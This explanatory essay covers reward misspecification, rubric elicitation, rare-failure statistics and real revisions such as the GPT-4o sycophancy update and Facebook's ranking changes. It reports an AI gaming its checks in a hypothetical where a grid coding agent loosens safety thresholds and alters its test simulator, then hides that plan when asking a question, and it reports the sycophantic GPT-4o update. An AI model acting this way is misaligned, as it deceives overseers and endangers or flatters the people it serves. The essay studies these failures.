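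An AI model is a doubtful substitute for human viewers. Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips, and Claude Opus 5 also rated the robots. The model was about as accurate as the people on robots with low benchmark scores. For the robots with the highest scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. The sample is small, but if the pattern holds, a model judge becomes less useful as the robots improve.

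The researchers also found faults in the evaluation itself. When they watched the clips the model had rated, they noticed that the camera angle in some of them hid whether the robot had done the task, so they made new videos. They also found that some task descriptions were wrong. Revising the reward could not have corrected either fault, because every round relied on the same videos and descriptions.

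### Finding criteria that a rubric lacks

Rubrics for language models have gaps partly because people write them before seeing the answers that training will produce. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) try to close these gaps during training.

In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks. One adds an unnecessary detail about solubility, which the rubric doesn't penalise, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which it doesn't reward.

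Their method looks for such differences at every training step. It compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, a pair at a time. A second language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. About eight criteria remain after duplicates are removed, which is a large addition to the original rubrics' average of 10 or 18, depending on the dataset.

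Rezaei and colleagues justify the approach with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can distort a training step:

distortion ≤ G × (sum of the sizes of the missing weights)

G depends on how sensitive the model's answers are to changes in its parameters. If the missing criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, adding the one with a weight of 5 halves the bound. The actual distortion may be much smaller than the bound, and the result assumes that people really care about any added criterion.

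The proof also shows that omitting a criterion doesn't change the training step if every answer satisfies it or none does, because it would add the same amount to every score. Comparing those answers couldn't reveal the criterion either, which is the same problem as with lava in Alice's tests. Suppose someone asks which painkiller to take, and none of the answers mentions pregnancy. No pair differs in that respect, so o3-mini can't identify the missing criterion by comparing them. Its instructions also forbid it to add criteria from its own knowledge that neither answer suggests.

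The researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several kinds of rubric. AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. A second version of the score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column gives the score on human-written rubrics for new questions.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length | Human-written rubrics |
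|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 55.4 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 61.0 |
| With a fixed list of general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% | 59.4 |
| With criteria from single answers added | 48.1% | 29.4% | 62.9 |
| With criteria from pairs of answers added | 55.0% | 30.4% | 63.2 |

Criteria from pairs added 8.6 points to the win rate but only 2.4 after correcting for length, so much of the apparent gain may come from longer answers. Comparing the current model with the original, instead of with the version from the previous step, gave a corrected gain of 3.5 points.

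These results are better evidence of discovery than the robot benchmarks, because the method found criteria that weren't in the measures used to test it. The model still improved on those measures. The new criteria often concerned evidence, practicality and needless detail. But a higher score doesn't establish that the people who wrote the rubrics had forgotten these things, or that they would agree with the new weights.

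The carbon dioxide example shows why someone should check the criteria. The paper treats "specific to CO2" as a desirable addition, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this claim would teach the model to repeat a mistake.

A later method, *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), generates pairs of answers to compare one rubric with another, and is meant to discourage unnecessary criteria. The generated answers could in principle differ in ways that the trained model's own answers never do. The comparison still relies on a language model, which may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code. The method also revises the rubric for each question separately, so every round adds to the computation required.

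### Looking for cases that written rules don't settle

Designers can also test a written specification before a system learns from it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025) generates cases in which a specification gives no guidance or contradicts itself.

Suppose the parcel company's rules tell the robot to wait at the door until someone takes the parcel and never to block the pavement. Both rules seem sensible, but they conflict at a house whose front door opens directly onto a narrow pavement. A language model could write such a case for every pair of rules. With 20 rules there are 190 pairs, so a person could read all the cases in a day or two.

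A gap in the rules is harder to find than a contradiction, because there are no two rules to compare. Designers could test for gaps by giving several models the same rules and the same case. If half of the models would leave a parcel with a neighbour and half would take it back to the depot, the rules probably don't settle what to do.

Agreement among the models is less informative. They might all avoid running over a sleeping dog because they learned from human writing that people would object, even if the rules don't mention animals. That omission matters little as long as the robot runs on a similar model, but it could matter a great deal if the company used the same rules to write a reward for a simpler controller. The models might also agree because they all miss the same thing.

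### Whose knowledge the search uses

Each method depends on someone, or some model, that can recognise the problem once it appears.

| Method | What it can bring up | Whose knowledge it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Informative test environments | Bad behaviour where existing features conflict | The people who built the pool, and the designer who watches |
| Automated reward revision | Terms and weights that lower a known score | Whoever defined the score, and the language model |
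| Criteria from pairs of answers | Qualities in which the sampled answers differ | The language model that compares them |
| Generated cases for written rules | Contradictions, and some cases the rules don't cover | The language model that writes the cases, and the people who review them |

A search for missing variables should easily find the dropped kerbs in the parcel robot example. A language model asked to write difficult cases for the robot would very likely include someone in a wheelchair, and probably ice as well. The search would add little on frightened pedestrians, because the team already knows about them and knows it has no way to measure the problem.

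A language model trained on accounts of thieves following delivery vans might list the burglars as a risk. In that case, only the team would have failed to foresee them, and consulting a source that covers more would have been enough. A model is much less likely to list a harm that has no precedent in anything people have written.

A model that lists burglars as a possible omission will probably list many other things too. Suppose it lists 200, of which ten matter. If the designer accepts 80% of those ten and 10% of the rest, she ends up with eight real omissions and 19 false ones. Adding all 27 to the reward would make the robot give up speed or care for things that don't matter. She could instead watch for them in a street trial, but she would learn little from a short trial about any that happen only once in several thousand trips.

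## How long does it take to meet the rare situations?

A street trial can go perfectly and still prove little about rare accidents. Suppose the parcel robot makes 1,000 trips without knocking anyone over. If the chance of a fall were p per trip, the chance of 1,000 trips without one would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 1,000. This is an example of the rule of three, by which the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons as a caution about complication rates of zero. To show with the same confidence that falls happen less than once in 100,000 trips, the company needs about 300,000 trips without one. Ten robots that each make 20 trips a day would take about four years.

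Fatal crashes are so rare that showing a self-driving car is safe can take years of test driving. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares the risk of dying in a car crash to the chance of winning the Powerball jackpot with three tickets for every mile driven. That is about one death in 97 million miles, so self-driving cars would need some 290 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 13 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate to within about 20% takes roughly 100 deaths, or nearly 10 billion miles at the same rate. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), puts the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concludes that test driving alone can't demonstrate a car's safety before its release.

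*AV Safety Incidents, Near-Misses, and Lessons Learned from Production Deployments*, an online compilation, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis drove 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. That provides a lot of evidence about common kinds of crash. But even if nobody had died in those miles, the rule of three would still allow a death rate as high as one per 57 million miles.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that such calculations assume nothing is known about a car except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so they start with some confidence in it. Suppose a car causes either one death per billion miles or one per 50 million, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Given the same record, someone who began with even odds should now be 87% sure that the car is the safer kind,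 while someone who began 90% sure should be 98% sure. The contributor also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### How much of the log is new

The parcel company can also learn from incidents that do happen. Suppose its log holds 1,000 incidents, and 40 of them are each the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, applied earlier to the Seagate executives' objectives, puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new type at about 40/1,000, or 4%. This is because an incident picked at random from the log, had it arrived last, would have been of a new type only if no other incident shared its type, which is true of 40 in 1,000.

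The same figure implies that if the engineers fixed every type of incident in the log, and the fixes worked, incidents would still continue at an estimated 4% of their old rate.

The estimate depends on how someone sorts the log. If "near miss with a cyclist" is one type, it may have 60 entries. If the sorter also distinguishes the junction, the weather and the colour of the bicycle, nearly every entry is unique and the estimated missing share approaches 100%. The estimate also ignores severity, so the missing 4% could be scratched paint or broken hips. If nobody records when pedestrians are frightened, the estimate leaves those events out too.

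### Fixing faults as they appear

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield worked on the reliability of software whose engineers correct each fault when it first causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a limit on how often such software can still fail after t hours of use. A fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λt) of staying hidden that long. Its expected contribution to future failures is therefore

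λ × e^(−λt)

After 10,000 hours, a fault that shows up every 1,000 hours contributes almost nothing, because the engineers have almost certainly found it. A fault that shows up every million hours is probably still there, but it adds at most one failure per million hours. The worst fault is in between, at λ = 1/t, or once in 10,000 hours. Its contribution is 1/(e·t), where e is about 2.718, and no fault can contribute more. With N faults at the start,

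failure rate after time t ≤ N/(e·t)

Software with 100 faults will therefore fail on average at most about once every 272 hours after 10,000 hours of use, and once every 2,718 hours after 100,000. To calculate this, the engineers need to estimate the number of faults, but not how often each one occurs.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that repairs don't affect other faults, and that each fault causes failures at a constant rate. Small departures from these assumptions have a limited effect on the bound. If engineers need to see each fault d times before they can fix it, the bound is d times as high. A repair that introduces a new fault sets progress back, but the same bound applies to the new fault from the time it is introduced.

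The bound agreed fairly well with records from several real systems, though most of the data came from high-volume industrial products, which fit the bound's assumptions. For one telephone switch, the time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. It fell again after long use, apparently because engineers were installing switches at new sites, where different settings and call patterns triggered faults that had not appeared at earlier sites.

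In practice the bound is usually pessimistic, because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, later derived a tighter bound for faults whose rates vary widely, as earlier research suggested they do in real software. But their original paper also mentions an extreme case in which a program has infinitely many faults, each infinitely rare, and correcting the ones that appear leaves its failure rate unchanged.

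### Two robots that fail equally often

A program with finitely many faults can behave almost as badly as one with infinitely many. A street robot that faces a great many rare hazards comes closer to this than a warehouse robot that faces a few fairly common ones.

| | Warehouse robot | Street robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards at the start | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each one occurs | Once in 10,000 hours | Once in 10 million hours |
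| Failure rate at the start | One per 1,000 hours | One per 1,000 hours |
| Hazards fixed in 10,000 hours | About 6 | About 10 |
| Failure rate after those fixes | 37% of the old rate | 99.9% of the old rate |

The street robot's engineers fix more hazards but gain almost nothing from it. Inside the company their work would look productive, since they repair every failure and never see it again. Bishop and Bloomfield's formula doesn't help them either, because for 10,000 hazards after 10,000 hours it allows a failure as often as every 2.7 hours, hundreds of times worse than the robot has ever been.

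The street robot needs 10 million hours to cut its failure rate to 37% of the old rate. A thousand robots running continuously could do that in about 14 months, but they would cause more than 6,000 failures in that time. A larger fleet would take less time, but just as many people would get hurt.

The two companies could find out which kind of robot they had by logging incidents for 10,000 hours before making any repairs. Each would expect to log about ten. In the warehouse, about four of the ten would be of a type seen only once, and on the street nearly all would. If hardly any types repeat, a company has reason to expect little from further repairs of this kind, although ten incidents are too few for a reliable estimate.

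All this assumes that each repair removes one hazard. If one repair took care of 100 related hazards, the street robot would in effect have 100 hazards, each occurring once in 100,000 hours, and 10,000 hours of repairs would cut its failure rate by about 10%. Omitted variables often link hazards like this. A term in the objective for people's comfort could cover a child on a scooter, a man with a stick and a queue outside a bakery, while a rule about bakeries would cover only the queue. Designers gain a great deal by asking what several odd incidents have in common before they write the next penalty.

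### The heavy tail in driving

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) makes the same comparison for cars. Koopman imagines two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, which he equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first car has 100 possible surprises, so its engineers see each one about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. The second has 100,000, each expected once in 100 billion miles. Its engineers see about 1% of them, and fixing all of those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

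Koopman calls a distribution of events heavy-tailed when it contains so many rare events that their combined risk is large, even though each is unlikely. In his post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that test-driving a car and fixing each failure might never make it acceptably safe, and that the car would also have to detect when it faces something new.

Test tracks and simulators don't avoid the problem because, as Koopman notes, they test only what somebody has thought of. Running the same tests until the car passes them all is even worse. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the pesticide paradox, where the software ends up free of the bugs those tests can find but still has slightly different ones.

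Driving has so many rare situations partly because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. In one of Koopman's examples, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go once the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign. Just 30 ordinary objects or conditions can form 435 pairs and more than 142,000 sets of five. Most of those sets need no special treatment, but nobody can tell in advance which ones do.

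Koopman's billion-mile cars are hypothetical, and on one slide he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Nobody has counted the hazards on real streets, and the count would depend on how finely someone divided the hazards into types. Still, he reports in a later essay that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and now realise there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He adds that retraining on an edge case doesn't always fix it. He thinks companies should aim to catch enough edge cases that people can accept the remaining risk, and that this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

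Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who help when a car's confidence is low. Designers then don't have to foresee the situation, but the car must detect that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly the situations designers didn't foresee. A missing term in the objective makes detection harder, because a robot that frightens people can still score well, and nothing in its score would trigger a request for help.

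The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* goes further than Koopman and claims that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails at all. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, that repairs eventually reduce the street robot's failures but may take longer, and allow more accidents, than anyone would accept.

### When each fix changes what happens next

These tools all assume that the mix of situations stays the same. Bishop read RAND's graph as meaning that 100 cars could match the human crash rate after driving 10,000 miles each. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Martyn Thomas added that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they were compared with.

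A system that optimises its objective breaks this condition by itself. Suppose 20 short cuts save the parcel robot time, and each does some harm that its objective ignores. The robot always takes the fastest one. The company notices the harm the same evening and adds a penalty, so the next day the robot takes the second fastest. After 19 days, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula with N = 20 gives an upper bound of harm on 39% of days. But the robot still does harm every day, because each penalty makes it switch to a short cut it had never used.

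A clean record also becomes less informative when the reward changes. A thousand safe trips under last month's reward are evidence about last month's behaviour. Once the robot has retrained on a new reward, it may drive somewhere else, so strictly speaking the count for the rule of three starts again.

A strong optimiser is good at finding gaps in an objective. The company closes the last of the 20 short cuts on the twentieth evening, whereas a robot that wandered at random might have taken years to reveal them all. This makes a strong optimiser useful in a simulator, where the gaps do no harm. On the street, the outcome depends on how many short cuts there are, whether people notice each one and how much damage it does before they notice.

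### Too many failures to list

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that with a very capable system, the main difficulty is the number of such gaps. They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the system achieved them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensor readings, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The outage count falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

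Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can typically patch a failure once they have identified it, and that no single bad outcome is inevitable. But they think there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

Their main theorem turns this into a minimum amount of information that a safe objective must contain about what people want. It compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and does little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that competently maximises a random objective rearranges the world into something that nobody wants. The theorem calls a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between those two. The bound is

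information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here v is the threshold, and b, the average value plus half a standard deviation, is a baseline for what a capable system achieves with an uninformed objective. The attainability p is the chance that a capable system could bring about the easiest outcome to attain if it aimed for it, averaged over the environments it might face.

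The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the environment will allow. If only one safe outcome in a million is attainable, she needs to list roughly a million safe outcomes for the system to have one it can use.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracketed term is 2.33 bits. At an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits.

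| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 21 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 291 gigabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion billion | 291 petabytes |

The 291 kilobytes in the top row is about as much plain text as a short novel, and developers already train systems on far more than that. The theorem gives only a minimum, so an adequate objective might need more. But the claim that a safe objective is out of reach requires much more extreme numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the brackets alone to reach a terabyte at this threshold, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

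### Are the outcomes really unrelated?

Attainabilities can easily be tiny if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. If the record includes 100 coin flips that the agent can't influence, no particular record has a better chance than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in a million trillion trillion, and the bound becomes astronomical.

But nobody cares how the coins land, which the theorem ignores because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one record is good therefore learns nothing about another that differs by a single flip. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. Members of a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula then uses the attainability of a whole group. If the records with the same grid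 performance form one group, however the coins land, and the agent can always reach some member of that group, the bound shrinks to 2.33 bits.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalising, by grouping similar outcomes, helps much in practice. Their argument covers environments without randomness and assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments. Under that assumption, a group is no easier to reach than one of its members. The coin flips violate the assumption even if they are predetermined, because each record is attainable only when its flips match the real ones, while the group is always attainable. Many differences between futures, such as timestamps or the order in which customers call, are like the coin flips. The argument therefore doesn't show that generalisation fails to help, and they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

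The mistake bound for a machine that already has every relevant feature is the opposite extreme, because each correction to that machine carries over to all future tasks. Specifying ten weights between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.01 takes only about 76 bits. Real objectives are somewhere between that and a list of unrelated outcomes. Omitting a variable moves a designer towards the list, because without a feature for people's comfort she has to exclude the bakery queue and the man with the stick separately.

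The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the environment makes attainable. This assumption seems too strict, since people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. For example, a vase in the middle of a table is some evidence that its owner wants it to stay there.

### Weaker optimisation and later corrections

Marklund and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the danger. One is to limit the system's capability. They prove what they call Goldilocks' law, which concerns a system that maximises

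λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance from harmless default behaviour)

A higher λ means stronger optimisation. If some default behaviours are better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ will make the system do better on average than the default. The proof uses a proxy that is mostly noise with a small component of the true objective, and optimising weakly for this proxy helps on average.

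Developers already do something similar when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original behavior. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the push should be, and a weak push may bring only a tiny gain. Marklund and colleagues regard the loss of useful capability as a serious drawback.

Their other proposal is to keep learning what people want while the system runs. The designer can give feedback on what she sees, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and look for evidence of people's wishes in its surroundings. The main theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Much of the information needed to fix the objective in advance concerns situations that never arise. A designer who answers questions as they come up needs to judge only the outcomes that are attainable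 in the actual world, which could be a much smaller task.

The answers still have to come in time, and the agent has to ask the right question. The coding agent might ask whether fewer outages are worth a higher electricity bill without mentioning that it plans to loosen the safety thresholds, and get a sensible reply to the question it asked. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

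## What have revisions of real systems found, and what did they miss?

Companies have had to correct real systems while millions of people were using them. Published accounts and leaked documents let us trace a few missing variables from the first warning to the repair.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

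OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety, and adherence to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a term to an objective can change which answer scores highest, even if no one removes an old term. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the frank answer wins by 0.2. The flattering answer wins once the user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

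The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. If three changes each move the balance 0.08 towards flattery, no single change overcomes a lead of 0.2, but together they move it 0.24, which does. Only tests of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and it did well on most of the company's standard sets of test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. But that test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, a model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both the reward and the test.

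Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company had no launch test for sycophancy either, so it had only a few people's unease to weigh against good figures. It relied on the figures, and later called this the wrong decision.

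The omitted variable here was known but not measured. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. As with the hospital software that ranked patients by cost, a rough measure was probably feasible, since the company was adding sycophancy tests to that process within days of withdrawing the update.

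The omission became more serious as people's use of ChatGPT changed. OpenAI says people were relying on it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. Flattery may do much more harm to someone deciding whether to break off contact with their family than to someone who wants feedback on a limerick.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company corrected the fault this quickly partly because anyone could recognise it in a single conversation and the old version was still available.

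Besides the new sycophancy tests, OpenAI promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. That promise may matter more than the tests, which cover a single known fault, because testers can feel uneasy about a problem nobody has named yet. It will also cause false alarms, and OpenAI hasn't explained how uneasy testers must be to stop a launch.

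In its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction isn't on the longer list of improvements it published a few days later. Even if the company measures satisfaction, that won't show whether users benefit, because someone whose chatbot has agreed with them for a year may be very satisfied but worse off. The company also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which could let people who enjoy flattery choose it.

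Outside concern continued after the company withdrew the GPT-4o update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published three months later, compares the company's statements with its actions. It starts from a newspaper article about people who spiraled after asking a chatbot questions. That concern goes beyond a single update, and restoring the previous version would have left in place whatever sycophancy it already had.

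### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's News Feed would favour posts that start conversations and rank posts from friends and family above those from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that research had linked passive viewing to worse well-being than interaction with other people. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result of the change. Facebook was thus trying to account for well-being, which the News Feed's previous goal of helping people find relevant content had left out.

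The company also had a business reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually stop using the site. Facebook's data scientists never worked out why.

Facebook couldn't directly measure whether an interaction was meaningful, so it assigned points to each type of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

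Before those multipliers are applied, a photo of a new baby with 120 likes and 6 significant comments would score 300 points. A post that starts a quarrel and gets 10 likes and 40 significant comments would score 1,210. The formula has no term for tone, so congratulations and insults count equally. A BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying attracted 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they would have scored as much as 480,000 likes.

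Facebook had anticipated one way to exploit the new ranking, and Mosseri promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. But posts can also get comments by making people angry, which the announcement didn't address. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

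The omission arose partly because tone is harder to measure than the number of comments. Publishers and politicians also had no reason to adapt to the new ranking until it took effect, so a test on existing posts couldn't show their reaction.

Within months of the change, in the summer of 2018, company surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained by email that the ranking was rewarding divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. In April 2019 an internal report described similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement.

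These witnesses had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties could use the algorithm to excuse their own nasty campaigns. But the complaints came from several countries and agreed with what Facebook's own data scientists found. The change also led people to find posts from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful, and it slowed the decline in comments.

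In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to be reshared in chains, but only for civic and health information. When a team proposed extending this, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to a memo by the team's leader, he said the company wouldn't launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the measure whose side effects the team was trying to correct. A change that discourages quarrels will tend to reduce the number of comments, so judging it by comments favours the old formula. In August 2021, about three and a half years after introducing MSI, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

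### Five likes for an angry face

From 2017, Facebook's ranking formula counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. An employee warned that this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news (Nieman Lab, 2021).

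Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the weight on the anger reaction to 4 in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020, and to zero in September 2020. In 2019 the company had rejected a proposal to treat the emotions differently, and an employee later wrote that the voice of caution had won. One argument for keeping the weight was that, as some staff pointed out, posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

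Averages across the site would hardly have revealed the problem, because angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. In 2020 people clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have carried only about 3% as much weight as the likes. The formula could also count dislike in a post's favor. Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to press the angry face to show that they disliked something, although this could make Facebook show them more of it.

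After the weight on angry emoji reached zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. The company could therefore have made this change years earlier without losing activity. But angry comments still counted like any other comment.

Another attempted repair let Facebook halve the score of a post it judged to be bad, but this failed for posts with very high scores. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed, and a score of a billion would have needed about 22 halvings to fall to an ordinary level. A team that tested the penalty on typical posts would have found that it worked.

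### Facebook's answer

Facebook rejected the newspaper's account. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that the company wilfully ignores inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes have trade-offs worse than the problem. He was answering a series of articles and didn't discuss the 2018 change. A spokesperson defended the change in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The spokesperson said that engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative, and that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

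Both of the spokesperson's points could be true without answering the researchers' narrower claim that publishers and parties had changed what they posted because of the formula.

Evidence from outside the company is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) describes data from the tracking company NewsWhip in which articles on divisive topics had risen. Other researchers found that engagement with local Republican parties' pages rose sharply around the end of 2018, and only on Facebook. In Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, one of them says the timing fits, but they can't establish the cause without access to the algorithm. Facebook's parent company, Meta, called the findings implausible.

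### What people click and what they say they want

Facebook's critics relied mostly on complaints and leaked memos. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured Twitter's ranking directly by comparing the tweets it selected with the tweets users said they wanted.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including whether they wanted to see more like them. This comparison takes account of whom people had chosen to follow.

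The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results normally vary.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

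If anger followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the political ones less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company judging the ranking by usage would have concluded that it worked.

What users say they want is hard to include in an objective, because platforms collect clicks constantly but survey answers rarely. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Someone may linger on a tweet because it is interesting or infuriating, and the time spent doesn't distinguish between the two.

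Milli and colleagues also simulated a revised objective. From each person's roughly 20 tweets, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The result was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents. A ranking based on what people say they want therefore has its own omission, because it doesn't account for the people those tweets attack. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more of their own side.

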